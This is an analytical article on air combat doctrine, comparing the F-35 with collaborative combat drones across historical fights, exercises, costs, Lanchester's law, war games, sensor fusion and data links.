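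In Stillion's imagined battle, this group meets eight stealthy enemy fighters flying at supersonic speed. The drones and the large aircraft detect the fighters' heat from different directions, and their computers combine the bearings to locate each fighter, using short bursts of radar if necessary. The crew fires two long-range missiles at each one, and the drones turn away to gain time. Stillion assumes every missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. Each fighter has a 25 per cent chance of surviving both, so on average six of the eight are shot down. The crew orders the drones to fire two smaller missiles at each of the remaining two, and he expects both to be destroyed.

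That last step is less certain than it sounds. By his numbers, the chance of destroying both remaining fighters is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, so at least one would get through in nearly half of such fights. The example illustrates how the idea could work but does not test it, and it assumes that the enemy never detects the drones or the large aircraft and that the data links keep working.

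Advocates of the F-35 can use only part of this argument. Stillion's case for better sensors, stealth and networks fits the jet, but he thinks a larger aircraft would have more room for sensors, cooling and missiles and could fly much farther. The physical limits he describes apply to the F-35 and every other small supersonic fighter. In Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*, Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, called Stillion's argument "a pretty revolutionary idea about airpower". The U.S. Air Force has kept the idea of drones under a human leader, but it has since ordered another fighter, the F-47, to lead them.

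### What the victories cannot show

The database holds only 59 claims from after about 1990, and more than half come from the Gulf War. Stillion notes that the winner of these fights almost always had better sensors and longer-ranged weapons, and usually had help from controllers on the ground or in a radar aircraft. When one side has all these advantages at once, it is impossible to tell from the record which mattered most.

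The database also does not show what happens to an air force that gives up speed and agility. The pilots who won in 1991 flew F-15s and other fast, agile jets. They may seldom have needed those qualities, or their opponents may have avoided some fights because of them. No large, slow aircraft in the database fought the way Stillion proposes. The American trials he cites from the late 1970s and early 1980s found that situational awareness mattered most, but that speed, manoeuvrability and range also affected the outcome.

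The evidence for the value of shared information by itself is stronger. In a 2005 RAND study that Stillion cites, pilots in simulated fights more than doubled their ratio of victories to losses when they had a data link as well as voice radio.

Stealth on both sides could bring fighters closer together again. A radar signal spreads out and weakens on its way to the target and again on the way back, so detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects. A radar that detects an ordinary fighter at 40 nautical miles would detect one that reflects a hundredth as much at about 13. A popular unofficial comparison puts the F-35's cross-section at that of a golf ball. If so, a radar that detects a fighter with a cross-section of one square metre at 40 nautical miles would detect the F-35 at about 7.5, a distance that two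 jets closing at 1,200 knots would cover in less than 25 seconds.

Modern radars are better than those of the 1990s, and infrared sensors or another aircraft's radar may detect a stealthy jet earlier. But a long-range missile is useful only if someone can find the target at long range. Stillion acknowledges that fast, agile aircraft might continue to dominate, and that his concept would be difficult or impossible to carry out if the enemy disrupted the data links. He recommends keeping the stealth fighters already on order as a hedge.

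### The F-35 against an F-16

In January 2015 a test pilot flew an F-35A against an F-16 in a series of mock dogfights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group critical of the F-35, counts 17 of them. A fighter pilot who rebutted the criticism wrote on the website Fighter Sweep that the F-16 was a two-seat model carrying two external fuel tanks. The tanks would have made the F-16 less agile than usual.

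The F-35 still did badly. Military.com obtained the pilot's report, and *Pentagon Defends F-35 After Report Says it Can't Dogfight* (2015) quotes its finding that the jet "remained at a distinct energy disadvantage for every engagement". Energy here means speed and height, which an aircraft loses in a hard turn. The pilot who can regain them faster has the advantage in the next turn. The F-35 could raise its nose very steeply, but doing so used so much energy that the pilot had little left for manoeuvring afterwards. The pilot also found the helmet too large to turn far enough to see an opponent behind the aircraft.

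The F-35 programme office replied that the test jet, known as AF-2, was built for studying how the aircraft flies. It lacked the software for the F-35's sensors, the coating that helps hide it from radar, and the equipment that lets a pilot aim missiles with the helmet. The office added that the F-35 was meant to kill from long range, and that four F-35s had beaten four F-16s every time in simulated combat.

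Most of the office's reply does not address manoeuvrability. Better sensors would not have changed how the jet turned, and Military.com pointed out that the office did not really dispute that finding. The missing helmet-aimed missiles are a better objection, since they could have let the F-35 pilot shoot without winning the turning fight. The trial is good evidence that an early F-35 turned worse than an F-16, but not much evidence about whether the F-35 would have won a real fight that began 40 miles apart.

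Planners in the 1990s had asked for manoeuvrability comparable to the F-16's, so the F-35 also fell short of the programme's own standard. The explanation that it was never meant to dogfight came later.

### Red Flag

Two years later the F-35A took part in its first Red Flag, a large U.S. Air Force exercise over Nevada in which "blue" forces fight "red" ones that imitate an enemy. Thirteen F-35s flew in it from 23 January to 10 February 2017 and destroyed more than 15 enemy aircraft for each F-35 lost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35As Score High Marks in First Red Flag* (2017). By the end of February the Air Force was giving the ratio as 20 to 1, according to The Aviationist's *Red Flag confirmed F-35 dominance with a 20:1 kill ratio* (2017).

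It is unclear what the ratio measures. F-22s, F-15Cs and British Typhoons fought on the same side as the F-35s, supported by radar and jamming aircraft. TWZ's *Let’s Talk About Those F-35 Kill Ratio Reports From Red Flag* asks whether the F-35 pilots made all the kills themselves or whether the figure includes enemies that others shot down while F-35s were present. The red side's F-16s were among the oldest in the Air Force and had no infrared search sensors, which are one of the main threats to a stealthy jet. The Air Force also published no ratios for the other fighters, so the available figures don't show how much the F-35 added.

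Garbarino's *F-35A proving its worth at Red Flag combat exercise*, the Air Force's own account, describes F-35s destroying advanced ground defences while F-22s dominated the air threats. Forces News reported that up to about 24 red aircraft could be in the air at once, and that each could return three or four times after being "killed". That makes good training, but real pilots who had just lost 15 jets while shooting down one would probably change their tactics or stop attacking.

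Lieutenant Colonel George Watkins, who commanded one of the F-35 squadrons, told Breaking Defense that "the kill ratio isn't that important". He and his pilots talked more about what they could see. Pilots who had flown older jets at Red Flag for years said they now knew who was who, who was in danger and where to go next. The F-35s also directed F-16s and other older aircraft in large missions and passed them information over Link 16, a data link that most Western fighters carry. The 388th Fighter Wing's *Hill Airmen, F-35 a lethal combo at Red Flag* describes a later exercise in which an inexperienced F-35 pilot warned another pilot of a threat ahead and then "killed" it.

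These reports are better evidence than the kill ratio for the F-35's usefulness as a sensor and command node, because they describe pilots doing that job. But they come from people whose units fly the aircraft, and pilots' praise doesn't show how many more friendly aircraft survived because of the F-35. The Air Force could find out by running the same scenarios with and without F-35s and comparing each side's losses.

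### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Just after midnight on 7 May 2025, Indian aircraft struck targets in Pakistan, and the two air forces fought in the dark for about an hour, each staying inside its own airspace. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), a Reuters report based on interviews with Pakistani and Indian officials, cites an estimate that about 110 aircraft took part.

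A Chinese-built Pakistani J-10C fighter shot down at least one Indian Rafale with a PL-15 missile. Pakistani officials say the missile came from about 200 kilometres away, and Indian officials say even farther. The Indian pilots believed they were out of range because Indian intelligence had put the missile's reach at around 150 kilometres.

Pakistan had connected its Chinese fighters to a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft through its own data link, Data Link 17. Experts told Reuters that J-10C pilots could use the surveillance aircraft's radar picture, so they could keep their own radars off and approach undetected. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, said the winner was "the side that had the best situational awareness". He did not think the battle proved either Chinese or Western aircraft superior.

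The losses remain disputed. Pakistan claims it shot down five Indian fighters, including three Rafales, according to TWZ's *China’s J-10C Fighter*. India has not acknowledged losing a Rafale, but the head of the French air force said he had seen evidence that India lost one, along with two other aircraft. Pakistani officials say they jammed Indian sensors and communications. Indian officials deny that this blinded the Rafales but concede that it disrupted their Russian-made Sukhois. An Indian general accused China of supplying Pakistan with live information during the fighting, but he offered no evidence and Pakistan denied it.

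Of the recent fights, this one comes closest to what Stillion described, and both air forces were well equipped. Small Wars Journal published an argument that Pakistan's linked network of sensors and weapons had beaten more advanced Western aircraft. But a large, slow aircraft at the back did the sensing, and the fighter received the information and fired. That is closer to the Joint Strike Fighter studies of the 1990s, in which the jet mostly took data from the network, than to the speeches that describe the F-35 as a "sensor node".

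The two sides fought at long range partly for political reasons, since neither government sent its fighters across the border. Pakistan's advantage did not last. India changed its tactics, and by 10 May it was hitting Pakistani air bases with cruise missiles. Officials on both sides say one strike hit a surveillance aircraft in its hangar.

### Air combat in 2026

On 4 March 2026 the Israeli Air Force announced that an F-35I had shot down an Iranian Yak-130 over Tehran. It was the first time an F-35 had shot down a crewed aircraft. The Israelis disclosed no other details, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings 2026). The Yak-130 is a trainer that can carry weapons, so the victory is weak evidence of how an F-35 would do against a modern fighter. It does show that Israeli F-35 pilots could attack other aircraft while operating over the enemy capital, which is part of what the services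 bought the jet to do.

General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told the Senate in July that a Ukrainian F-16 had shot down a Russian fighter for the first time. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘Incredible work’* that Ukraine's air force had announced the loss of a Su-35 earlier that month. Some Russian channels credit a Patriot ground-based missile instead. The Su-35's manufacturer says that its radar can detect a fighter at up to 400 kilometres in a narrow search, far beyond the range of the 1990s radar in Ukraine's F-16s. The Su-35's missiles also have a longer range. If the F-16 did shoot down the Su-35, the better radar and longer-range missiles did not decide the fight. Ground radars may have helped the Ukrainian pilot, but that is a guess.

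Several of the year's other losses came from misidentification. Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait during the campaign against Iran, according to Congressional Research Service figures reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the military's preliminary assessment, which blames "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces.

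The investigation may find a cause unrelated to sensors, but a pilot can track an aircraft accurately and still misidentify it. In 1991, American forces flew far more aircraft over Iraq than the Iraqis did and shot down none of their own in the air. Thirty-five years later, with better data links, they and their partners shot down at least four American fighters in a year.

Meanwhile, air-to-air missiles are gaining range. *AIM-424 "Malice" Very Long-Range Air-To-Air Missile Emerges From The Shadows* (Rogoway, 2026) describes a U.S. Navy missile, made public in August, for the F/A-18E/F, the F-35C and a future Navy fighter. The farther a missile can fly, the more the pilot who fires it depends on someone else to find the target and confirm that it is hostile.

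### What is left of the dogfight

From the First World War to May 2025, the pilots who knew more about where everyone was usually won, and since 1991 much of that knowledge has come from other aircraft. The evidence for this part of the "sensor first" argument is strong, but the evidence that a fighter should be the aircraft supplying the knowledge is much weaker. In both the Gulf War and the India-Pakistan battle, a large radar aircraft supplied it from behind the front.

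The case for the F-35 is that such aircraft may not be able to get close enough in a war with China or Russia. Stillion estimates that they would have to stay at least 200 nautical miles from enemy territory to avoid the best ground-based missiles, and enemy fighters could threaten them even farther out. A stealthy fighter could fly closer and do some of the sensing. That is a good reason to want the F-35 as a sensor. Red Flag suggests that it can do the job in an exercise, but no public record yet shows it doing so in battle against a comparable air force.

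Close combat remains possible when long-range combat goes wrong. Two stealthy jets may detect each other late, jamming may cut off the radar picture, or pilots may run out of missiles and be unable to leave. Roughly half the missiles that U.S. Air Force pilots fired in the Gulf War missed, even against a weaker opponent. Rule changes can also bring back close combat. If the friendly-fire losses of 2026 lead commanders to require a closer look before firing, their pilots will have to fly within range of the enemy's helmet-aimed missiles.

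The 2015 trial suggests that a long turning fight is a bad idea for an F-35 pilot in that position. It would be better to fire a helmet-aimed missile early and leave, though the opponent may be able to do the same.

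## What do drone wingmen add that more fighters would not?

An F-35 pilot who wants to stay hard to detect carries four missiles in the jet's internal bays. If half of them miss, as roughly half did in the Gulf War, she can expect to shoot down two aircraft before she has to go home. More F-35s would bring more missiles, and drones would too, for somewhat less money. But drones mainly add aircraft that the enemy has to find and shoot at, and that a commander can lose without losing a pilot.

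The Air Force calls this "affordable mass", a phrase Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, used when he set out his plans for the drones in March 2023. He argued that buying only F-35s and F-15EXs would result in "an unaffordable Air Force", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### Too few fighters and too few pilots

American law requires the Air Force to keep at least 1,145 fighters assigned to combat units. In May 2026 it had 1,098, according to the Congressional Research Service. It wants 1,558 by 2035, a goal that also counts backup and reserve aircraft. To reach that goal, it would have to buy about 100 F-35s and 24 F-15EXs a year by 2030. It requested 38 F-35s for 2027 and projects buying only 48 a year by 2030.

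Many of the jets it does own cannot fly on a given day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the share of F-35s able to carry out at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* forecasts that the average Air Force fighter will be available only 45 per cent of the time in 2040, because stealthy jets have proved harder to maintain than older ones and will make up more of the fleet.

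The Air Force is also short of pilots. In fiscal 2024 its vice chief of staff said it had 1,900 fewer than the 19,136 it needed, and it has missed its target of training about 1,500 new ones a year. At a plausible ratio of 1.25 pilots per jet, 500 extra fighters would need 625 pilots, more than a third of a year's output. Five hundred drones would need no pilots on board, but they would still need mechanics and someone to direct them.

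Officially, the drones do not replace any fighters. The Air Force leaves them out of its goal of 1,558 fighters, and the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have both drafted bills that would keep them out of the legal minimum. If the Air Force planned to fly 500 drones instead of fighters, it would presumably want to count them. For now it is asking for both, which makes it harder to judge the drones' value against that of the jets they compete with for funding.

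### What the aircraft cost

An F-35A, the Air Force's version, costs $92.0 million in the two latest production lots, up from $82.5 million in the previous three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is the "flyaway" price, which Breaking Defense describes as the cost of a jet with all the equipment it needs for delivery. The Air Force's 2027 request averages more, about $142 million per jet ($5.4 billion for 38), presumably because it includes items the flyaway price leaves out.

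Kendall wanted a CCA to cost about a third as much as an F-35. That target rises with the fighter's price, from $27.5 million if an F-35 costs $82.5 million to almost $31 million if it costs $92 million. In April 2024 he told a House subcommittee that each drone would cost $25 million to $30 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that the CCA was doing "much better" than a third of the F-35's price but declined to give a figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*.

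The 2027 budget request allows a rough check on the price of each drone. The Air Force wants $996.5 million to begin buying the drones and about $1.37 billion to continue developing them, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). The purchase money would buy about 40 drones at a little under $25 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026) expected nearer 30, since the first aircraft off a production line usually cost the most. At 30 drones, the price would be about $33 million each, although the money also has to cover some spare parts.

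These amounts are small beside the spending on crewed jets. At a hearing in May 2026, Representative John Garamendi told Air Force leaders that their budget did not match their enthusiasm for drones, citing $1.4 billion for CCAs against $7.4 billion for F-35s and $5 billion for the F-47 (Air Force Times, *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury*, 2026). His CCA figure matches the development money alone. Adding purchases brings the total to about $2.4 billion, still less than half the request for the F-47, which has yet to enter service. The Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026) lists a total F-35 request of $21.4 billion across all the services, up from $13.2 billion the year before.

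### Where the figure of 1,000 came from

The programme's best-known number, 1,000 drones, also comes from Kendall's speech of March 2023. He assumed two drones for each of 200 new fighters, which became the F-47, and two for each of 300 F-35s. He said this was an assumption for planning such things as training, ranges and squadron organisation, not a decision on how many to buy. When reporters asked why he had picked 300 F-35s, given that the Air Force intended to own 1,763, he called the figure "somewhat arbitrary".

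The ratio was also a guess. Kendall had earlier spoken of as many as five drones for each fighter, but he settled on two because a more ambitious design might run late and over budget. Eighteen months later, *AFA 2024* (Rosenberg, 2024) reported that the service was considering more than two.

At $27.5 million each, 1,000 drones would cost $27.5 billion, enough to buy about 300 more F-35As. The drones could carry 2,000 missiles if each carried two, while the jets could carry 1,200. The jets would also need several hundred pilots whom the Air Force does not have.

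Since then the Air Force has changed its targets several times. In 2024 Kendall expected to have just over 100 drones delivered or on order in the first batch, and 1,000 to 2,000 in the long run. In April 2026 the Air Force planned for more than 150 before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, raised the target in September to at least 500 in service by 2032, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

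The new target no longer follows from Kendall's calculation. The Congressional Budget Office expects the first F-47s in 2034, so the drones of 2032 would have to fly with jets the Air Force already has. Giving two drones to each of its 185 F-22s would take 370, leaving 130 for 65 F-35s. At $27.5 million a drone, the target would also cost about $13.75 billion, nearly fourteen times the 2027 purchase request, so Congress would have to approve much larger orders very soon.

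### Eight missiles, two ways

The following comparison assumes that an F-35A costs $92 million and carries four missiles internally, and that a drone costs $27.5 million and carries two. The prices exclude missiles, fuel, crews and upkeep.

| Group | Price | Missiles | Aircraft | Pilots at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two F-35As | $184 million | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| One F-35A and two drones | $147 million | 8 | 3 | 1 |
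| One F-35A and three drones | $174.5 million | 10 | 4 | 1 |

One F-35A with two drones carries as many missiles as two F-35As and costs $37 million less, a saving of 20 per cent. When an F-35A cost about $80 million, the total was $135 million with drones and $160 million for two fighters, a saving of 16 per cent. The saving is modest, and it would shrink if the drones cost more than planned.

An air force that only wanted to carry more missiles could do better with an F-15EX, which can carry twelve, though enemy radar can detect them. Extra aircraft to carry missiles, including drones, are also of little use if the Air Force runs short of the missiles themselves, and an AIM-120 costs about a million dollars.

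The difference between the groups is larger once the enemy starts shooting. Suppose an enemy missile destroys one aircraft at random, because the pilot who fired it cannot tell the F-35 from the drones. The pair of F-35s always loses a jet worth $92 million, half its missiles and possibly a pilot. The mixed group loses its F-35 only one time in three, and its average loss is $49 million and fewer than three missiles. If the drones fly well ahead, the enemy will probably hit one of them first, which lowers the average loss further.

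An enemy who fires two missiles at every target would also need six for the mixed group and four for the pair. If the drones attract enough missiles, they could cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. But an enemy pilot who can pick out the F-35 will fire at it, and if it is shot down, the drones have to switch to another command aircraft or return to base.

Aircraft far apart can also combine their infrared bearings to locate a target, as in Stillion's imagined battle. A second F-35 could do this as well as a drone, probably with better sensors, but a commander will send a drone closer to the enemy.

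Basing drones at many scattered airfields would also mean an enemy had to hit more places to destroy the force on the ground. The Air Force already plans to fight from such airfields instead of a few large bases, a concept it calls agile combat employment. The Congressional Research Service notes that drones there could add sensors and long-range weapons to the fleet.

### Lanchester's square law

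The classic argument for greater numbers comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who in 1914 described battles with a pair of equations. Suppose Blue has *B* aircraft and Red has *R*. Each Blue aircraft destroys Red aircraft at a steady rate of *b* per minute, and each Red aircraft destroys Blue aircraft at a steady rate of *r* per minute. Red then loses *bB* aircraft per minute, and Blue loses *rR*.

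If every aircraft can fire at any enemy throughout the fight, the difference between *bB*² and *rR*² stays the same until one side has nothing left. The sides are evenly matched when *bB*² equals *rR*². Because the formula squares the number of aircraft but not their effectiveness, a side outnumbered two to one needs aircraft four times as effective to draw.

The larger side in an air battle fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 20 aircraft fight 10 of equal quality, the 20 should destroy all 10 and have about 17 left, since 17² is roughly 20² minus 10².

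The square law overstates the case for drones because missile combat violates most of its assumptions. By that law, three drones, each a third of the price of an F-35, would match one F-35 even if each drone were only one-ninth as effective.

The law assumes that everyone is within range and can see a target, which is seldom true at long range. Suppose that four F-35s surprise eight enemy fighters and fire two missiles at each. With the 50 per cent hit rate that Stillion assumed, they destroy six of the eight on average, as in his imagined battle, before the enemy can fire back. Seeing the enemy first lets the F-35s overcome being outnumbered two to one without the missiles four times as good that they would need under the law.

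The aircraft in Lanchester's model also never run out of ammunition. If the same four F-35s meet sixteen fighters, they can fire one missile at each and will destroy about eight, leaving no missiles for the other eight. Numbers therefore matter even to a side that sees first. Eight drones would increase the missiles from 16 to 32 and raise the expected victories from eight to twelve, provided that the pilots and software spread the missiles evenly among the targets.

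Missile fights also happen in bursts. Both sides may launch before either side's missiles arrive, in which case shooting down an enemy aircraft does not prevent the losses its missiles cause. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes later wrote equations for missile battles between ships that treat each exchange as a salvo and subtract the missiles that the defenders stop. Hughes's equations suit air combat better than Lanchester's, but neither set covers a force in which some aircraft depend on orders from others.

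Stillion's evidence points to the importance of awareness and Lanchester's to that of numbers, so the value of a cheap drone depends on which effect dominates. If the drones give the F-35 pilot earlier warning, they help under either account. If they only carry missiles, they help most against a large enemy force and may make little difference against a small one.

### What the war games found

A war game is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions for each side, and umpires or software work out the results. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, published by the Mitchell Institute in February 2024, describes the best-known public war game about these drones. The players, including people from the Air Force and industry, had to win control of the air during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and could use several imaginary types of drone.

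The American teams sent large numbers of drones ahead of their fighters as a first wave, rather than keeping them alongside as wingmen. The drones were still carrying out a human plan. They were meant to act as decoys, jam radars, find targets and make the Chinese side use up missiles, so that the crewed aircraft could follow against weaker defences.

The institute's ties to the Air Force make it a friendly sponsor, and Lawrence Stutzriem, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on the institute's 2018 paper in favour of such teams. The players probably wanted the drones to be useful. The game still offers ideas about how experienced officers might use the aircraft, and their preference for sending the drones first is worth taking seriously.

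The Air Force's own games may have had more influence. The service first imagined its second batch of CCAs as stealthy, expensive aircraft. It reconsidered after war games found that large numbers of simple drones would be more valuable in a Pacific war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. That result contradicted the service's plans, which makes it a little more credible than one that confirmed them. But the Air Force has not published the scenarios, the assumed prices or the losses, and outsiders cannot check how the games treated the drones' weaknesses.

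War games can reveal tactics and problems that planners have overlooked, but they are poor at predicting who would win because the designers must decide in advance how often a missile hits or a radar detects a drone. If the designers assume that data links survive jamming, the game cannot test whether they do. Neither set of games settles whether the Air Force would gain more by spending the same money on fighters.

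### Price growth, runways and upkeep

Prices of military aircraft, including the F-35, tend to rise. In its latest acquisition report, the Pentagon raised its estimate for buying all the American F-35s by $51 billion, to $536.2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a usable capability. The assessment covers 104 expensive programmes but has no separate entry for the CCA, so it cannot serve as an outside check on Helfrich's account of the price.

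The drone program has some protection that the F-35 program lacked. Two companies, General Atomics and Anduril, are building the first types, and the Air Force can shift orders from one to the other. It can also buy a different design for the second batch without waiting for a generation of fighters to wear out. Nine companies were working on ideas for that batch in early 2026. Helfrich said that some of the designs would cost less than the first drones and others would cost more but do more.

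Range is a harder problem. *Army Recognition* estimates that the General Atomics drone can fly more than 1,300 kilometres from its base, fight and return. An F-35A can go about 1,100 kilometres on internal fuel. Guam is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, so neither aircraft could fight there from Guam without refuelling on the way. Okinawa is close enough, but well within reach of Chinese missiles.

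So even with the drones, the Air Force still needs tankers and nearby bases, and adding more drones could increase that need. Each drone needs fuel, weapons and a runway, and bombing an airfield can ground drones as well as fighters. Supplying many small airfields takes more trucks and people than supplying one large base. The Air Force knows this, and Helfrich said it was asking whether the second batch should be able to operate without runways or fly 2,000 miles.

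Drones might cost less to maintain and operate than additional fighters. A fighter has to fly often, even in peacetime, because its pilot needs the practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that pilots could train with drones largely in simulators, so the real ones could spend much of their time in storage. They would then need fewer repairs and less fuel. This saving is only a forecast, since no air force has kept hundreds of these drones for years and then tried to use them at short notice. The research service also lists storing and transporting them among the issues for Congress.

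### Can a commander afford to lose one?

The case for mass depends on the drones being attritable, and critics object to using that word for a jet that costs $25 million or more. The MQ-9 Reaper costs about $30 million and was not designed to be disposable, but the Air Force does risk it. The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks, and American commanders kept flying them.

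That experience suggests that the absence of a pilot matters more than the price. When a fighter is lost, its pilot may be killed or captured, or a rescue mission may put more people in danger. But the Air Force could tolerate losing those seven Reapers because it had many others and was not fighting an equal opponent. In a war with China, it might lose that many drones in an hour.

Kratos, an American company, says its MQ-58 Valkyrie drone now costs $6 million to $8 million (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). Three or four of them cost about as much as one CCA at $27.5 million. A drone that is cheap because it carries poor sensors or few weapons may work well as a decoy but poorly as a scout, so price alone is not enough to determine which is the better buy.

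How fast factories can replace losses matters as much as what each aircraft costs. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35s to all customers worldwide in 2025, and a war could destroy jets much faster than that. This is the main argument of a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described in Defense Daily's *CSIS Study Backs Steeper CCA Ramp Than USAF Plans*. The study called for more than the 100 drones the Air Force then planned to have by 2029.

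A commander's willingness to lose drones will probably depend on how many are left. Ten drones at $27.5 million each cost $275 million, about as much as three F-35As. An air force with 500 drones could accept losing ten in a day's fighting. An air force with only the first year's 30 or 40 would lose at least a quarter of its drones, and its commanders might hold the rest back from the missions they were bought for.

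## How does an F-35 gather a picture and direct drones without revealing itself?

A drone flying ahead has to send reports to the F-35 and receive orders from its pilot, and the enemy can pick up any radio signal between them. The F-35 stays hard to detect mainly by receiving far more than it sends. When its pilot has to send something, the jet can aim a narrow beam at another aircraft instead of broadcasting in every direction. This suits a formation of F-35s, but most other aircraft lack the matching radio. In the tests that companies and the services had announced by October 2026, no pilot controlled a CCA from a flying F-35.

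### Looking and listening

The F-35's main sensors are its APG-81 radar, a targeting camera, a set of infrared cameras around the airframe and an electronic warfare system (Laird, 2026, *F-35 Quarterbacks and CCAs*). The radar gives the most complete information, including a target's direction, distance and speed, but it is also the one that sends out energy to search.

A radar signal weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the target receives far more of it than the radar does. If a fighter with a radar cross-section of one square metre is 100 kilometres away, the signal reaching it is about 126 billion times as intense as the returning echo. The radar's large antenna makes up much of the difference, and its computers can search for the exact signal it sent. Even so, the target's warning receiver can usually detect the radar more easily than the radar can detect the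 target. The F-35's APG-81 radar can make itself harder to detect by moving its beam almost instantly and varying its signal, but a pilot who wants to be sure it doesn't reveal her keeps it off.

The infrared cameras do not transmit any signals. Six of them are mounted in the aircraft's skin and together cover every direction, so they can warn of a missile launch even behind the pilot. A camera measures direction very precisely but cannot measure distance directly, and clouds block its view.

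The third method is to listen for enemy radars and radios. Antennas around the jet pick up their signals, and the computers compare each one with a library of known signals to identify its source. Marosko and General Jeffrey Harrigian's *Fifth Generation Air Combat* (2017) calls these libraries mission data files and explains that the jet needs them to tell friendly, neutral and hostile systems apart. The enemy may change its signals once a war begins, so the jet depends on intelligence staff on the ground to collect the new ones, update the files and get them back to the squadrons quickly.

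Listening from one place gives a transmitter's direction but only a rough distance. Two jets far apart can locate it by crossing their bearings. But if an enemy pilot keeps his radar off, as Pakistan's J-10C pilots could in May 2025, the antennas have little to detect. The F-35 pilot then has to look for the enemy jet's heat, switch on her radar or get the information from another source, such as a drone with its radar on.

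### One track from several readings

Sensor fusion matches readings that belong to the same object and then combines them. Suppose the radar puts an aircraft at a bearing of 10.0 degrees, give or take 0.4, and a camera puts it at 10.4 degrees, give or take 0.1. A standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so the camera's reading counts sixteen times as much as the radar's. The combined bearing is about 10.38 degrees, with an error slightly under 0.1. The radar adds the distance, which the camera could not measure. At 100 kilometres, combining the bearings reduces the radar's sideways error from about 700 metres to about 170.

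If the two readings were of different aircraft, the same calculation produces one track where there may be nothing. Counting a reading twice is a subtler mistake. A jet might send a track to its neighbour and receive it back a moment later as if it were new information. If the software in the example treated the camera's reading as two independent ones, its estimated error would fall to about 0.07 degrees without any new information. Every extra aircraft that shares tracks, including a drone, creates more opportunities for this mistake, so the software has to know where each track came from.

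The pilot sees the result as symbols on a wide touchscreen and in her helmet. Marosko and Harrigian argue that this turns pilots into mission commanders, because they no longer have to operate each sensor separately. Laird says the F-35 already handles more information than one person can use, and he treats this as a foundation for directing drones. But a pilot with that much information may not have attention to spare.

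The picture also depends on computers that sometimes fail. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the 2026 review by the Pentagon's independent test office, says that instability in the mission systems may force a pilot to reset them in flight, with possibly severe consequences in combat. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the maintenance database cannot log the resets automatically and pilots have tended not to report them all. If the F-35 is the command node for several drones and older fighters, a reset may cut off their source of information at the same moment as it interrupts the pilot's own picture.

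### Two data links

Link 16 connects most of the fighters, warships and air-defence batteries that Western forces use. Its users take turns transmitting in short time slots, and the signal jumps among 51 frequencies in a coded order, which makes it hard to read and fairly hard to jam. But it broadcasts in all directions, so an enemy can detect a transmission without being able to read it. Two receivers in different places can then locate the transmitter by crossing their bearings, just as the F-35s do. Commanding drones over Link 16 would therefore make both the fighter and the drone easier to detect, according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*.

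F-35s can share data with each other through the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), which sends a narrow beam towards one partner at a time. Concentrating the energy into a hundredth of the sky around the aircraft makes the signal a hundred times stronger in that direction, or lets the transmitter use a hundredth of the power for the same strength. An enemy outside the beam receives only the small amount of energy that leaks out sideways. The jet must track its partner's position and keep the beam on it while both manoeuvre, which is much easier with three or four cooperating aircraft than with a whole force.

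The drawback is that very few others can join in. The F-22 has its own narrow-beam link, which cannot exchange messages with MADL, and neither works directly with Link 16. *JAPCC Perspective on the Fifth Generation Aircraft Discussion* (Perkins and Presa, 2017), written for NATO's air power centre, found that the two jets' links had "limited to no connectivity" with other aircraft. Engineers were already working on external pods and other translators, but in early 2025 TWZ still described such translation as work in progress.

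An F-35 pilot who wants to help an F-16 pilot therefore has to broadcast over Link 16 or send the data through a gateway, which is an aircraft or ground station that receives data on one link and retransmits it on another. A gateway can broadcast from a safer place, but it becomes a target, and the two fighters lose their connection if the enemy destroys it.

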